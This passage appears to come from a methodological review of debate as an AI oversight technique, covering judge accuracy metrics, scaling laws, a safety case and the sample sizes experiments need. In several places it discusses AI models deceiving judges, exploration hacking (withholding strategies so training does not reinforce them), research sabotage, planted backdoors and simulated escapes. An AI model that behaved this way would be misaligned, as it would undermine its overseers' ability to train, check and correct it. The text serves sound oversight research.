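J also shows how much a judge shrinks real differences between policies. Let s be the share of right answers the judge accepts, f the share of wrong answers it accepts, and x the policy's accuracy. The judge then accepts this share of all answers:

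acceptance rate = s × x + f × (1 − x)

If two policies differ in accuracy by Δx, their acceptance rates differ by (s − f) × Δx, or J × Δx. With a J of 0.4, a 10-point difference in accuracy appears as a 4-point difference in acceptance rate. This assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error with both policies, which stops being true once one of them learns to exploit the judge.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* recalculated its results and found that debate's lead for the larger Qwen pair on programming was 14.3 points in balanced accuracy but only 7.6 in ordinary accuracy. The proposer was right on 74% of problems, so better rejection of wrong answers affects only about a quarter of the ordinary score.

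The Matthews correlation coefficient, which Kenton and colleagues use to detect judge hacking, also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. As policy accuracy rises from 65% to 75%, the coefficient falls only from 0.62 to 0.60. At 95% accuracy it falls to 0.39, which could look like judge hacking even though the judge's error rates have not changed. The accuracies Kenton and colleagues report are too low for this to matter much, but an experimenter with a stronger policy should also plot J.

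### Whether telling the truth pays

Judge accuracy depends partly on which answers the models choose to defend. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, therefore measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. They run each question twice, with the model defending the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in the other. Let p be the probability that the judge gives the right answer when the model defends it, and q the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer when the model defends that one. Then:

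agent score difference = ln p − ln q

If p is 0.8 and q is 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. The difference is zero for a judge that believes everything, however often that judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore reject judge accuracy as a measure of oversight.

The logarithm magnifies differences between small probabilities. If p is 0.02 and q is 0.01, the score is 0.69, even though a policy trained on the probabilities themselves would gain only 0.01 by answering truthfully. In their experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used another version, based on squared errors, which simplifies to 2 × (p − q). If the judge only answers yes or no, the average of this score is twice Youden's J.

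The experiment used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Halving the reported scores gives the average difference between p and q, which was 0.68 to 0.71 for debate, 0.62 for an unaided judge, 0.61 when the judge read a single argument, and 0.14 to 0.18 for consultancy. Unlike the single-argument setup, consultancy let the judge ask questions, and the replies apparently misled it. Debate's lead over an unaided judge was less than 0.1, so most of its lead over consultancy comes from avoiding this harm.

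The models argued for wrong answers because their prompts told them to, so the experiment shows how much a model would earn by deceiving but not whether training would lead it to deceive. An average can also hide rare failures. If a model earns 0.7 more for arguing for the right answer than for a wrong one on 99 questions, and 0.9 less on one, the average advantage is still 0.68. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well.

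### When the debaters are much stronger

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes as the overseen model becomes more capable than its overseer. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess, where a player rated 400 points below its opponent is expected to win about one game in eleven. Each model had a general rating, based on people's preferences between chatbots, and separate ratings for how well it played each side of four oversight games.

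In debate, the judge's rating rose with its general ability on most question sets, while the debaters' ratings stayed nearly flat as their general ability rose. Engels and colleagues expected this because the debaters argue against each other. Stronger debaters can argue both sides better, which doesn't necessarily make the judge wrong more often.

They then used the fitted ratings to predict how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model oversaw a somewhat stronger one, which then oversaw the next, up to a model rated 400 points above the first. Overall success required every step to succeed. With the best number of steps, the predicted success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for a game of finding a hidden traitor, 10.0% for detecting backdoors in code, and 9.4% for preventing a simulated escape. The rates generally fell as the gap grew.

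Debate's success rate, which Elasky and colleagues cite as the highest of the four games, is less than two percentage points above chance. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time in debate, while random play almost never succeeds in the other games. Comparisons across games should therefore subtract the success rate of guessing, and comparisons across judges should include several sizes of gap.

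### The conditions in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside a company. The system works in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a report. The developer would have to defend four claims:

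1. Training has brought the system close to the best play in the debate game.
2. Near that level of play, the game rewards correct answers, so errors are rare.
3. Errors stay rare in use, because training continues on the questions the system meets there.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

Accuracy alone cannot support the claim about tolerance. Suppose a run involves 1,000 actions, 0.1% of actions are bad, and sabotaging the research takes five bad actions. The system then takes an average of one bad action per run. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of five or more in a run is about 0.4%. A system that took five bad actions in every fifth run and none in the others would have the same error rate but a 20% chance of sabotage. The experimenter therefore has to record whether errors cluster.

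Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. On that view, developers should plan tests before training instead of collecting favourable results afterwards.

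### Six tests of robustness

A procedure is robust if its benefits survive longer training, weaker supervision, deception and unfamiliar tasks. The table lists six tests and the claims in the safety case that each could support or undermine.

| Test | What the experimenter does | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy throughout training | Measures every checkpoint up to a fixed budget | Training approaches the best play |
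| Weaker judges | Repeats training with several judges | The game rewards correct answers |
| A policy trained to mislead | Starts from a model with a known hidden fault | Training approaches the best play |
| Arguments too long to check | Lengthens the argument but not the judge's reading time | The game rewards correct answers |
| New domains | Tests on a different kind of task | Errors stay rare in use |
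| No verifiable answer | Looks for contradictions and known biases | The game rewards correct answers |

Measuring accuracy throughout training also avoids a bias in comparing peaks. Kenton and colleagues chose each run's peak and estimated its accuracy from the same answers, which favors measurements that were high by chance. If the runs in each group were equally large, their published intervals imply about 1,600 answers behind each debate peak and 3,200 behind each lone-judge peak, so the debate measurements are noisier. If accuracy never changed and each peak were the highest of 20 independent measurements, the estimate would be about 2.0 points too high for debate and 1.5 for the lone judge. That difference would account for half a point of debate's 2.1-point lead. Using some questions to choose the peak and others to measure it would remove the bias.

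With weaker judges, how fast the judge's accuracy declines may matter more than how accurate it is at the start. In the runs with the weakened judge and a rebuttal, the Matthews coefficient started lower than in the runs with the stronger judge and one critique, but it fell at a similar rate, and the policy became almost as accurate. A test of the judge before training would have measured only the lower starting accuracy, not the rate of decline.

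Prompting a policy to mislead is a mild test, so the experimenter should also train a fault into a model. For example, the model could learn to approve any hospital program that contains a particular comment. The experimenter would then train a copy of this model with each procedure and measure how much of the fault remained. Buhl and colleagues are especially concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a successful strategy so that training will not reinforce it. As one check, they suggest freezing the policy and continuing to train its opponent. If the policy's reward does not fall much, the policy is less likely to have been winning because its opponent had held back.

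To test arguments that are too long to check, the experimenter could plant the same flaw in programs of 10, 100 and 1,000 functions, let the judge read only one function, and record how often a correct objection wins at each size. The cases should include obfuscated arguments, whose errors neither debater can locate, and arguments that change the meaning of a word. For example, a debater might use "outside data" to mean web forms in one sub-claim and every uploaded file in another. Buhl and colleagues warn that a judge who sees only the last sub-claim could miss the change.

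New domains need a separate test because Kenton and colleagues drew their training and validation problems from the same pool. Their critic learned to point out skipped steps, but also to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles seldom won a majority of the judge's votes in mathematics, but they might more often in security reviews, where people can reasonably disagree about what counts as an outsider.

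Oversight matters most for tasks without a verifiable answer, which are also the hardest to test. Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing human verdicts with the truth in mathematics and checking for known biases elsewhere, but they warn that the mathematics results may not carry over to other fields. An experimenter can also look for contradictions. If the judge accepts that a plan is sound in one debate and unsound in another, at least one verdict is wrong. If each plan is judged in two debates and 20% of plans get contradictory verdicts, at least 10% of all verdicts are wrong. This is only a minimum error rate, because consistent verdicts can also be wrong.

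### How many answers to collect

Kenton and colleagues report a lead of 2.1 points at an accuracy of about 74%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs this many independent answers in each arm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. For accuracies of 74.74% and 72.63%, n is about 6,800. A difference half as large would need roughly four times as many answers. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library that does this kind of calculation and can account for questions that are hard for both models.

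Answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, like votes with shared errors, so the experimenter needs more answers than if they were independent. *GYROval* (2026) gives the multiplier, which is the denominator of the formula for effective samples in a vote. With eight answers per question and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 1 + 0.5 × 7, or 4.5, so each arm needs about 30,600 answers to roughly 3,800 questions. Sampling eight answers per question instead of one reduces the number of questions needed by less than half.

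The correction could change the conclusion about peak accuracy. Kenton and colleagues gave debate a 99.87% chance of having the higher peak, but with a multiplier of 4.5 in both arms, that chance would fall to about 92%. The true multiplier is unknown, and the comparison might regain some precision if both arms had answered the same questions.

Using the same questions in each arm lets the experimenter compare the arms question by question, which removes much of the variation in difficulty. If each arm gives one answer per question and the correlation between the arms is 0.6, about 2,700 questions are enough instead of 6,800. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends such paired comparisons. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

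Testing more arms raises the chance of a false positive. With the eight planned comparisons among nine arms, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is about 34% if the tests are independent. Holm's correction, which *evalci* includes, reduces this chance by requiring the smallest of the eight p-values to be below 0.05/8, the next below 0.05/7, and so on. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired comparisons to more than two models in a single analysis.

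### Why training runs are the unit

A large number of answers can show that one trained policy is better than another. It cannot show that one training procedure is better, because repeating the same procedure with a different random seed produces a different policy. Let σ be the standard deviation of accuracy between runs, R the number of runs, τ² the variance of a single independent answer and n the number of answers per run. The variance of an arm's average accuracy is:

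σ²/R + τ²/(R × n)

More answers reduce only the part that contains n. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, and each arm has a single run. Even with unlimited answers, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the arms is 2.8 points, so chance could easily explain a lead of 2.1 points.

Kenton and colleagues had three lone-judge runs and four debate runs. If the standard deviation between runs were one point, a 2.1-point lead would have a 95% interval from 0.1 to 4.1. If it were 1.5 points, the interval would run from −0.8 to 5.1. An experiment designed to detect a lead of this size would need about five runs per arm in the first case and about ten in the second.

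Even if all four debate runs beat all three lone-judge runs, a result this one-sided, in either direction, would occur by chance 5.7% of the time, because it appears in 2 of the 35 ways to divide seven runs into groups of four and three. A fourth lone-judge run would lower this to 2 in 70, or 2.9%.

Evaluating more checkpoints from one training run is not a substitute for more runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats checkpoints from the same run as repeated measurements of that run. By that standard, 50 good checkpoints from the plateau of a debate run could show that the run was stable, but training with another seed might still lead to judge hacking.

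Before choosing the number of runs, the experimenter needs to estimate how much results vary between runs. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) did this by training one version of a model five times and fifteen other versions twice each, then pooling the differences between repeated runs. Two runs of each of the nine arms would allow a similar estimate. Pooling assumes that results vary by the same amount in every arm, which may be false here because training two players together can be less stable than training one. The arms with an opponent may need extra runs.
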